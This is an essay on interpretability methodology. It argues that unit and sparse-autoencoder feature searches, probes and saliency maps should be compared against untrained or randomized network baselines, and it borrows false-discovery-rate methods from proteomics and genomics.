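In 2017, Bau and colleagues took this claim as their default hypothesis and tested it by counting distinct detectors. They replaced the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet with 256 random perpendicular directions, which rotates the layer's axes. The usual search then found 80% fewer distinct detectors. With partial rotations, the number fell gradually as the rotation increased.

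Rotating a layer's activations destroys no information. A linear probe can still read the same labels, and the network gives the same outputs if the next layer's weights undo the rotation. A layer can therefore be equally useful to the network with many detectors or with few.

We would expect a large drop if single units carry the labels. Suppose one unit matches "airplane" and the 256 units are uncorrelated and equally variable. The correlation between that unit and a rotated one then has a standard deviation of 1/√256 ≈ 0.06, and the highest correlation among the 256 rotated units is typically only 0.17. If labels lay along random directions instead, rotation would leave the average count unchanged.

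The result is good evidence against Szegedy and colleagues' claim, at least for this layer, but it doesn't show that training aligned the labels with the units. ReLU acts on each unit separately in an untrained network too, so an untrained layer might also lose detectors when rotated. Rotating an AlexNet with random weights would test this.

Training conditions can also affect the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues found far fewer in an AlexNet trained with batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations during training, than in one trained without it. The network with batch normalization was nevertheless slightly more accurate (50.5% against 50.0%). They suspect that batch normalization makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes as it learns.

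### Why the residual stream is different

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found that the individual units of the residual stream (its own axes) were no more interpretable than random directions in small Pythia language models. They used an automated interpretability score, the correlation between a direction's real activations and those predicted from GPT-4's description. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents scored higher than both the units and the random directions, though only slightly in the last layer.

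The likely reason is that a transformer doesn't apply ReLU, or anything like it, to the individual numbers in the residual stream. ReLU makes axes special because it discards information along them. For example, it turns the pair of activations (−1, −1) into (0, 0), and no later weights can recover the original. Rotating the pair a quarter turn first gives (1, −1), which ReLU turns into (1, 0), so the information that survives depends on the axes.

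Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, made this precise. They looked for every invertible matrix A that has a matching matrix B such that, for all x,

ReLU(Ax) = B ReLU(x)

In a layer with ReLU, the only matrices that can be applied to the units and undone in the surrounding weights are those that reorder the units and multiply them by positive numbers. Without ReLU, any invertible matrix can be undone this way. Such a layer can therefore be rotated without changing the network's outputs, so the training objective does little to favor one set of axes.

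Some of the preference may remain. Cunningham and colleagues mention evidence that transformers tend to store some information along the residual stream's axes, probably because they are trained with the Adam optimizer. If so, the effect was too weak to make those axes easier to describe.

Godfrey and colleagues also repeated the rotation test on three ImageNet networks. In an ordinary ResNet-50, rotation lowered the share of units with a label. In a ResNet-50 trained without ReLU on the outputs of its residual blocks, rotation did not change the share. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no ReLU on those outputs, rotation increased the share.

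This comparison supports the explanation because it uses one kind of search throughout, whereas Bau and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues used different kinds of network and different scores. It isn't conclusive, because the two networks without ReLU had far fewer matching units before rotation, so there were fewer matches for rotation to remove. Also, if all axes were equivalent, rotation should not have affected ConvNeXt, so the increase needs another explanation.

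### Random dictionaries

An SAE's latents can point in any direction, not just along a layer's axes, so the natural baseline is a set of random directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares trained SAEs with variants that are partly random. An SAE's encoder determines when each latent is active, and its decoder holds the direction that each latent adds to the reconstruction. The frozen-decoder variant keeps the decoder's directions random, and the frozen-encoder variant does the same for the encoder. The soft-frozen variant lets the decoder's directions move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

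The paper's summary reports near ties with trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). But no single variant achieved all three. The interpretability and editing scores come from the soft-frozen decoder, whose interpretability is 0.88 in the main text, and the probing score comes from the frozen decoder. For one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the full comparison is:

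| Measure | Trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing, best single latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Choosing the best variant for each measure favours the random baselines. Across all models, layers and variants tested, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per SAE, so some of the differences that weren't significant may also be real.

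The scores also look closer than they are because they don't start at zero. Guessing scores 0.5 on probing. The editing test replaces some latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", aiming to make the model place Paris in Japan but still expect its people to speak French. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5. One frozen variant on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. The trained SAE scored 0.527, so a near tie on that model is very little evidence that a frozen variant works as well as a trained SAE.

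The soft-frozen variant is also far from random. Let s be a latent's starting direction and f a feature at right angles to it, both of length 1. The direction

0.8s + 0.6f

has length 1 and satisfies the constraint, and its cosine similarity with f is 0.6. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the similarity between a random direction and f has a standard deviation of only 1/√2304 ≈ 0.02, so 0.6 is far beyond anything luck would produce. A latent that started at 0.09, about the best of 73,728 random directions, could reach 0.67.

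The paper calculates that a given feature has a probability of less than 10⁻³¹⁵ of lying within the allowed range of any latent. That is correct, but it only rules out a perfect match, and a latent may be useful with a similarity of only 0.6 to a feature. A test with a stricter limit is more informative. When each latent must keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to its starting direction, rather than 0.8, its similarity to a feature at right angles to that direction can be at most 0.31. Under this limit, the probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

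Even these latents had a freely trained encoder, as did those with a frozen decoder. The encoder determines when a latent is active, and interpretability and probing both depend on that. The SAE with a frozen encoder is therefore the fairest random baseline for those two measures, and it did clearly worse than a trained SAE.

An experiment on artificial data gives a better reason to distrust the usual scores. Each data point combined about 20 of 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, and some directions were much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

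High scores therefore don't prove that an SAE has found the directions a model uses. These results don't show whether the model itself learned anything, since Gemma and Llama are trained. Heap and colleagues tested the opposite combination, trained SAEs on random models.

### Control tasks for probes

A probe has a similar problem, because it may have learned the labels itself instead of finding them in the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stays the same at every occurrence, so "dog" might always be a preposition. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and remember its label.

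A control task gives each word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears. A probe can therefore memorize the labels and apply them to the same words in new sentences, which wouldn't work if the labels were shuffled separately for each occurrence. Accuracy on the control task thus shows how accurate a probe can be by memorization alone. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

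They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. On its first layer, a linear probe labelled 97.2% of words correctly and reached 71.2% on the control task, which uses random labels, so its selectivity was 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units did about as well on the real labels (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the control task. With ten hidden units, the probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 80.6% on the control task. Dropout, a common way to discourage memorization, made almost no difference.

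Selectivity can also reveal a difference that an untrained network hides. For the linear probe, the results were:

| Source of the activity | Real labels | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers on ELMo's word embeddings | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

A probe on ELMo's second layer is hardly more accurate than one on untrained layers. But individual words are much harder to memorize from the second layer, so the probe probably relies on something more general, such as an actual representation of grammar. Extra noise in the second layer wouldn't explain this, because noise should lower accuracy on grammar as well as on memorization.

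*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best possible probe is a pure memorizer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a network's activity can't contain the answers to a random task. Its prompting method scored 74% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective probe tested, although another test in the paper had pointed the other way. The paper's objection is sound because a network that represents which word it received already contains everything the control task needs except the arbitrary list of labels.

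*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to encode the labels given the network's activity. A probe that has to memorize many words then needs a longer code, even if it is accurate, and the researcher doesn't have to tune the probe's size.

A control task can also target something other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when patched into the model. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can exploit position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.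 All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this second control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Researchers could apply the same idea when searching single units. For a label like "animal", they could form many random groups of words with the same frequencies as the animal words and record the best unit's score for each group. If "animal" scored no higher than these groups, the unit labelled "animal" would probably just happen to favour a few animal words.

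### Weight randomization and saliency maps

The title of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* echoes *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). Saliency maps highlight the pixels that matter most to a network's output. The 2018 paper compared a trained network's maps with those produced after replacing its weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down. In a second check, it compared them with maps from a network trained on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of the labels. A map that stays the same in either check can't explain what the network learned.

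Plain gradients and GradCAM passed these checks. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed as the weights became random. Their maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

Adebayo and colleagues used random weights to test explanation methods, while a unit search uses them to find out where a match came from. A unit's IoU can be correct even if the IoU in a random network is equally high.

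Their results also depended on how they measured similarity. For integrated gradients, a method that roughly multiplies each pixel by its gradient, the maps still looked like the original picture after randomization. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when plus and minus signs were ignored, but dropped to about zero almost immediately when they were included. The multiplication explains both results, because black background pixels have a value of zero and stay at zero whatever the weights are, so the outline of the object survives.

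*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) used the same check on a new saliency method, comparing maps from trained and random versions of one network. The average correlation was 0.28, the cosine similarity 0.36 and the IoU 0.04. The IoU needs its own chance level before it can be taken as evidence that the maps are almost unrelated. Two unrelated masks that each covered 8% of a picture would also have an IoU of about 0.04.

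Other critics found that the checks can give good maps low scores or bad maps high ones. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that noisy maps can score best because noise never resembles the original map. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on how one randomizes the weights, although Adebayo and colleagues got the same results with two distributions.

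*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result of a sanity check also depends on the pictures. If a picture contains only one object, a map for almost any network may highlight it. The researchers therefore made pictures with two objects and trained networks to classify one or the other. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed this modified check, so its earlier failure was partly due to the pictures.

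### No neutral null

Adebayo and colleagues note that a random network's architecture already favours some patterns, so an explanation that does not depend on the weights may still reveal something about the architecture. A related objection is that random and trained networks differ in the size of their activations and in how often their units are active, so a trained network might outperform a random one for reasons unrelated to the label.

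Some scores are immune to part of this. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by the same positive number changes neither its AUROC nor its correlation with a label, nor its IoU in Network Dissection. But the relative size of different parts of a network does matter. In the earlier example of a random transformer with 12 layers, each layer's output was as long as the current word's embedding. If each output were three times as long, the final state's cosine similarity with that embedding would fall from 0.28 to

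1/√(1 + 12 × 3²) ≈ 0.10

That is below the 0.15 expected from the most similar unrelated embedding, so the current word would no longer stand out. With outputs a tenth as long, the similarity would be 0.94. The same architecture could therefore have many single-word detectors or very few, depending only on the size of its random weights.

How often units are active can matter just as much. Suppose a study counts a unit as active whenever its value is above zero. A ReLU unit with random weights is typically active on about half of all inputs, so its IoU with a label that covers 1% of inputs can't exceed about 0.02. A trained unit that is active on 2% of inputs can reach 0.5. Network Dissection avoids this problem by making every unit active on the same share of pixels.

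The usual reply is to match the baseline to the trained network. Heap and colleagues matched the mean and variance of the weights. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer preserves their whole distribution. Neither method guarantees activity similar to the trained network's, because activity also depends on how the weights of successive layers combine. A researcher could match activity directly by rescaling each random layer's output and shifting each unit's threshold until the unit is active as often as its trained counterpart.

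However, matching gives the baseline some of the effects of training. If a unit is rarely active because it learned to respond to a rare object, a baseline with the same sparsity reproduces part of what the unit learned. It therefore makes sense to use both a matched baseline and a fresh initialization. If a trained network beats the fresh initialization but not the matched baseline, training did raise the score, but scale or sparsity may be enough to explain the increase.

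Another option, based on the second check of Adebayo and colleagues, is to run the unit search on a network trained on shuffled labels. Training on the same pictures has changed its weights, so its scale and sparsity may be closer to those of the normal network. A higher score in the normal network would then be evidence that the match depends on learning the real labels. The comparison would miss matches that a network can learn from the pictures alone, since the shuffled-label network could learn them too.

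## How should a baseline change what is reported?

Scores from untrained networks can show whether a trained network scores higher. They can also replace a fixed detection threshold, such as Network Dissection's 0.04, and be used to estimate how many of the reported detectors would exist without training.

### A threshold from untrained networks

The procedure has four steps:

1. Make several copies of the network with different random weights.
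2. Run the whole search on each copy, with the same images, labels and activation rule, and record every unit's best score.
3. Pool these scores and find the cut-off that only a few of them exceed, such as 1%.
4. Call a unit in the trained network a detector only if its best score exceeds that cut-off.

Ten untrained copies of a 256-unit layer give 2,560 best scores, and about 26 of them exceed the 1% cut-off. Each untrained unit gets its highest-scoring label, just as each trained unit does, so the cut-off already accounts for the number of labels tried.

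A single cut-off for all labels works badly, because untrained networks match some labels much more easily than others, such as colours in pictures and single words in text. If colours produce most of the high scores in the untrained copies, an object detector has to exceed a cut-off based mostly on colour scores. A better method is to record each untrained unit's best score for each type of label, such as colour or texture, and give each type its own cut-off. With six types at 1% each, up to 6% of untrained units could pass for at least one type. Keeping the total at 1% leaves only about four of the 2,560 scores above the cut-off for each type, which is too few to place it accurately, so more untrained copies would help.

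A separate cut-off for each of 1,197 labels brings back the problem of multiple testing. If each cut-off lets through 1% of untrained units, the average untrained unit would pass for 12 labels. A researcher can avoid this by dividing every score by the level that the top 1% of untrained units reach for that label, taking each unit's highest ratio, and choosing one cut-off for those ratios.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) used untrained networks to check a fixed cut-off. It looked for 175 features in the raw dimensions of three language models and counted a feature as discoverable if it scored at least 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5.

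| Model | Score, trained | Score, random weights | Features that passed with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.84 | 0.68 | 11 of 175 |

The cut-off is strict enough for the first two models, but 6% of the features in an untrained Mistral pass it, so Mistral needs a higher cut-off. The paper attributes the random models' scores above 0.5 to tokens with similar embeddings, which stay similar after passing through random layers. It suggests that the effect is stronger in Mistral because of its smaller vocabulary. These results come from one random seed, so the number of features that pass might differ with other random weights.

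### How many detectors would exist anyway?

If training leaves the unlearned matches alone, a trained layer should contain about as many of them as an untrained one. This gives a simple estimate:

unlearned share ≈ (untrained units that pass) / (trained units that pass)

The numerator is the average over several untrained copies with as many units as the trained layer. Here are some invented numbers for a layer of 256 units:

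| IoU | Trained units | Untrained units | Estimated unlearned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.04 | 120 | 30 | 25% |
| Above 0.08 | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| Between 0.04 and 0.08 | 60 | 27 | 45% |

The stricter cut-off gives a much cleaner list but discards about 33 detectors that training did produce. The last row is the first row minus the second. For a unit that only just passes the lower cut-off, the probability of a chance match is far higher than the 25% for the whole list.

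For the number-selective units, the estimated share is 12.8% / 9.6% ≈ 1.33. A share can't exceed 1, so either at least one assumption is wrong or the single untrained network had an unusually high count. Either way, the trained network has no excess to attribute to training. For the network that Zhang and Wu trained to count, the estimate is 12.8% / 68.4% ≈ 19%, so training would account for about four fifths of its number-selective units.

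The ratio will be too low if a researcher tries many cut-offs on the untrained copies, keeps the one that the fewest of their units happen to pass, and computes the ratio from those same copies. Choosing the cut-off with some copies and counting with others avoids this form of the winner's curse.

### Decoys in protein research

Biologists who identify proteins have used this kind of estimate for years. A mass spectrometer breaks peptides (short pieces of protein) into fragments and measures them, and a program then searches a database for the known peptide that best fits each measurement. Like a unit search, the program nearly always finds a best match, even when the correct peptide is not in the database. Researchers estimate how often these matches are wrong by repeating the search on a decoy database of shuffled or reversed sequences, where every match is false.

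*Assigning Significance to Peptides Identified by Tandem Mass Spectrometry Using Decoy Databases* (Käll, Storey and colleagues, 2008) uses decoy matches to estimate how many matches with real peptides are false, in a set of 34,499 measurements from yeast. Above a score of 3.0 there were 3,849 matches with real peptides and 219 with decoys, so the estimated share of false matches was 219 / 3,849 ≈ 5.7%.

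They point out that this is slightly too high, because all the decoy matches are false but some of the real ones are correct. They estimated from the low scores that 86% of the real matches were false, which lowers the 5.7% to 4.9%. The same reasoning applies to units. In the invented layer, 136 trained units and 226 untrained units fall below 0.04, a ratio of about 0.60. If training left about 60% of the units unchanged, only those can have unlearned matches, and the estimate falls from 25% to 15%. But training usually changes every unit at least a little, so the uncorrected 25% is the safer figure.

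The ratio can also move in the wrong direction, falling when the cut-off is loosened. In the yeast data, 919 real matches and 4 decoys scored above 4.14, while 1,294 real matches and still 4 decoys scored above 3.98. Käll and colleagues solve this by giving each match a q-value, the lowest estimated false share among all the cut-offs that would accept it. A study could list a q-value for each detector in the same way.

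Decoys depend on the assumption that "target and decoy false positives are equally likely", as *False discovery rate estimation using candidate peptides for each spectrum* puts it. A decoy database changes the list of possible answers and leaves the measurements alone, much as shuffled labels do, whereas an untrained network supplies decoy units. The arithmetic is the same, but with an untrained network the ratio estimates unlearned matches instead of chance matches. *Improved results in proteomics* uses separate false discovery rates for different classes of peptide, which is comparable to using a separate cut-off for each type of label.

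### Empirical nulls and knockoffs

A baseline can also come from the trained network's own scores. Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, proposes this kind of baseline for studies that test thousands of genes. In theory, the z-scores of irrelevant genes follow the standard normal curve. Efron instead fits a normal curve to the central peak of the observed z-scores, assuming that most scores near zero come from irrelevant genes, and calls this curve the empirical null.

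Choosing between a theoretical and an empirical curve can reverse a result. In a comparison of two groups of breast cancer patients, the Benjamini-Hochberg method found 107 genes with the theoretical curve and none with the empirical one, because the central peak of the scores was wider than the theoretical curve. In a study of HIV, the peak was narrower, and using the empirical curve raised the number of genes from 22 to 180. Shuffling the patients did not reveal the problem in the breast cancer data. The shuffled scores were close to the theoretical curve because shuffling removes the effects of correlated measurements and of unrecorded differences between patients.

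An empirical null, a curve fitted to the central peak of a layer's scores, would show which units stand out from the rest of their layer. It can't separate learned from unlearned matches, because every score comes from the trained network. Efron also assumes that at least 90% of the cases are irrelevant. If half the units in a layer have learned matches, many of them are in the central peak, and the null is fitted to them too. A baseline from an untrained network doesn't need this assumption. Because that network processes the same inputs, near-duplicate photographs can raise its scores too.

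Knockoffs, which Enkhbayar used on SAE latents, come closest to a guarantee. Barber and Candès (2014), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, let a regression add the variables and their knockoffs (artificial copies) one by one. Each pair gets a number W. Its size shows how early the first member of the pair came in, and it is positive if that was the real variable and negative if it was the knockoff. For a useless variable, the two signs are equally likely. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many useless variables have large positive ones, and the method accepts variables with W ≥ t at the lowest t for which

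(1 + number of W ≤ −t) / (number of W ≥ t) ≤ q

Here q is the permitted false discovery rate. The added 1 matters when counts are small. If the 60 and 3 in the invented example came from one trained and one untrained network, adding 1 would raise the estimate from 5% to 6.7%. If no untrained units were above the cut-off, the estimate would be 1.7% instead of zero.

Barber and Candès can prove that their method controls the false discovery rate because they construct the knockoffs so that the signs are random for useless variables. The ratio for units is an estimate without such a guarantee, because an untrained network is not constructed to be interchangeable with the unlearned part of a trained one.

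### When the estimate is wrong

Training may remove unlearned matches, which would make the ratio too high. If training removed 20 of the 30 unlearned matches in the invented layer, only 10 of the 120 detectors would be unlearned, or 8% instead of 25%. Baek and colleagues found more face units in an untrained AlexNet than in one trained on pictures without recognisable faces, which suggests that training can remove such matches.

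Training can also add matches that have little to do with learning a label. Suppose training makes units less active, and 60 units now pass only because they are active about as often as some common label is present. The ratio would still be 25%, even though these units would make up half of the detectors. A baseline matched for how often units are active would reveal them.

If the initial weights are available, a researcher can test the assumption that unlearned matches survive training one unit at a time. Suppose 30 units pass before the first training step. If most of them still pass for the same labels after training, the assumption holds. If nearly all have lost their labels or switched to others, the ratio is probably too high. This check works for neurons and channels but not for SAE latents, because an SAE trained on the initial network has different latents from one trained on the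 final network.

Processing errors can make the baseline too high. Several studies have reported that untrained networks predict activity in the visual cortex at least as well as trained ones. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) re-examined such a result for V1, the first visual area of the cortex. In one set of brain scans, an untrained network did better than the trained one when the pictures were 224 pixels wide, but not at 32 pixels, the size used in training. The paper traces this lead to a convention for normalizing the data. Unless the analysis removes each unit's average response, the measured similarity between two pictures depends largely on how strongly each one activates the network overall, and this effect was greater in the untrained network. In a second data set, which included eight people and was normalized in its standard way, the untrained network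 was never ahead. Someone relying on the first comparison alone would have concluded that training makes no difference or does harm.

### What to report besides the count

A count of detectors does not show how strong they are. The network that Baek and colleagues trained with added face pictures had fewer face units than the untrained one, but its face units were more selective. A study could report each detector's score next to the best scores for the same label in the untrained copies, for example an IoU of 0.12 against an average of 0.03.

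Dividing this difference by the spread among the untrained networks shows how unusual the score is, not how large the improvement is. Random networks can be so alike that even a small gain is many standard deviations. In the geography experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the trained model's final layers beat the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, even though random layers already kept most of the geographic information in the embeddings.

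The spread over initializations is worth reporting in itself. Baek and colleagues found an average of 250 face units per untrained network, with a standard deviation of 63. If units passed the test independently, the standard deviation would be only about √250 ≈ 16, so the units of a network tend to pass or fail together, and testing more units in one network can't replace testing more networks. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) found similar instability in tiny networks of about a dozen neurons, using a measure of how many groups of neurons are linked. For one architecture, five of 12 results from untrained networks were higher than the matching trained result. For another, all 12 were lower, and the highest was 327 groups, against 346 after training. With one random seed, a researcher could have found the untrained result either above or below the trained one for the first architecture.

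The interpretability scores in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also come from single runs, so the small gap between trained and partly random SAEs may be partly due to chance.

For both the trained and untrained networks, scores should also come from inputs that weren't used to choose the labels. Otherwise, the search inflates both sets of scores, so the ratio may still be roughly right but the scores themselves will be too high. Readers also need to know how many pairs the researcher searched, including any labels or cut-offs that were tried and dropped.

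A full report for the invented layer might take two sentences: "We searched 306,432 pairs. On held-out images, 60 of 256 units had an IoU above 0.08, compared with an average of 3 (range 0 to 7) in ten untrained copies." A reader can recompute the 5% from these figures.

Broken down by type, the same totals can look very different. The 120 and 30 units above 0.04 might consist of:

| Type of label | Trained units | Untrained units | Estimated unlearned share |
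|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| Textures | 30 | 5 | 17% |
| Objects | 60 | 1 | 2% |

The overall figure of 25% describes none of these groups well. There is a strong case that the layer learned to detect objects, but almost none that it learned to detect colours.

Averages can also hide differences between layers. If all 100 units in one layer have an IoU of 0.05, and another layer has 10 units at 0.32 and 90 at 0.02, both layers average 0.05, but only the second has strong detectors. In the Pythia experiments, trained and random models had similar average scores although their latents differed in token entropy. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract latents are and routinely comparing trained models with randomized ones.

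The extra compute is a reasonable objection to running these baselines. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that the comparisons usually need little, since shuffling labels or rotating a layer takes at most one more pass through the network. Untrained copies of an image classifier also need little compute because they skip training. SAEs are the exception, since each random model needs its own SAE, which took 70 hours for the largest Pythia model. A study of that size may have to use only two or three random models and report that number.

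### A low bar

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* supports testing against random networks but calls it "a low bar". The test rejects explanations that fit a random network equally well, but several incompatible explanations can pass it, because they may all fit the trained network and not a random one. Statisticians call a question non-identifiable when even unlimited data of the kind collected could not single out one answer.

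Two labels can easily cover exactly the same pixels in a collection of images. For example, "airplane" and "object in the sky" do if every airplane in the collection is in the sky and nothing else is. Any unit, in a trained or untrained network, then has the same IoU with both labels, so comparing it with a baseline can't show which label fits better. Adding more photographs of the same sort wouldn't help, but adding a picture of an airplane in a hangar or a kite in the sky would.

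The paper gives a minimal example of a network whose output has several possible explanations. The input is either 0 or 1, two units A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Three explanations reproduce the output perfectly: the network relies on A alone, on B alone, or on both. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle the matter, because A and B are interchangeable. But forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the output 1, which the explanation with B alone doesn't predict. Forcing B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way, leaving only the explanation that uses both.

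Until somebody does such a test, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one. For a unit search, that means listing every label whose score can't be distinguished from the best one. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. That seems right, as long as nobody later reports those hypotheses as findings without testing them.

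A low bar is still worth checking, since the sentiment probes on BERT did not clear it.

### What interventions add

An untrained network is a poor baseline for interventions, which test whether a network uses a unit. An untrained classifier already performs at about chance, so silencing a unit can't make it much worse. Heap and colleagues had a similar problem with a standard SAE test, which replaces a layer's activity with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how much worse the model predicts text. They note that the result isn't meaningful for random models, which predict text very badly either way.

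The baseline for an intervention therefore has to come from the trained network. One option is to silence other units that are about equally active, as in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*. Another is to repeat the intervention with partly random latents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, latents held near random directions edited facts as well as trained ones did, so a successful edit is not by itself evidence that training the SAE found the right latents. Other interventions do distinguish trained SAEs from partly random ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test of how well one can control the model's answer by changing only a few latents when it completes sentences like "John gave a drink to". SAEs with a random decoder did much worse than trained SAEs.

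An intervention that has no effect can also mislead. In the example with A and B, silencing either unit alone has no effect because the other still carries the input, so someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that the network uses neither. Silencing both, or forcing one of them on, reveals the mistake. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which units back each other up.

A clear effect from silencing a unit shows only that the network uses the unit. The label may still describe just part of what the unit responds to. Suppose silencing an "airplane" unit makes a scene classifier worse at recognising airfields. If accuracy falls just as much on photographs of airfields without airplanes, the classifier must be relying on something else that activates the unit, such as a runway.
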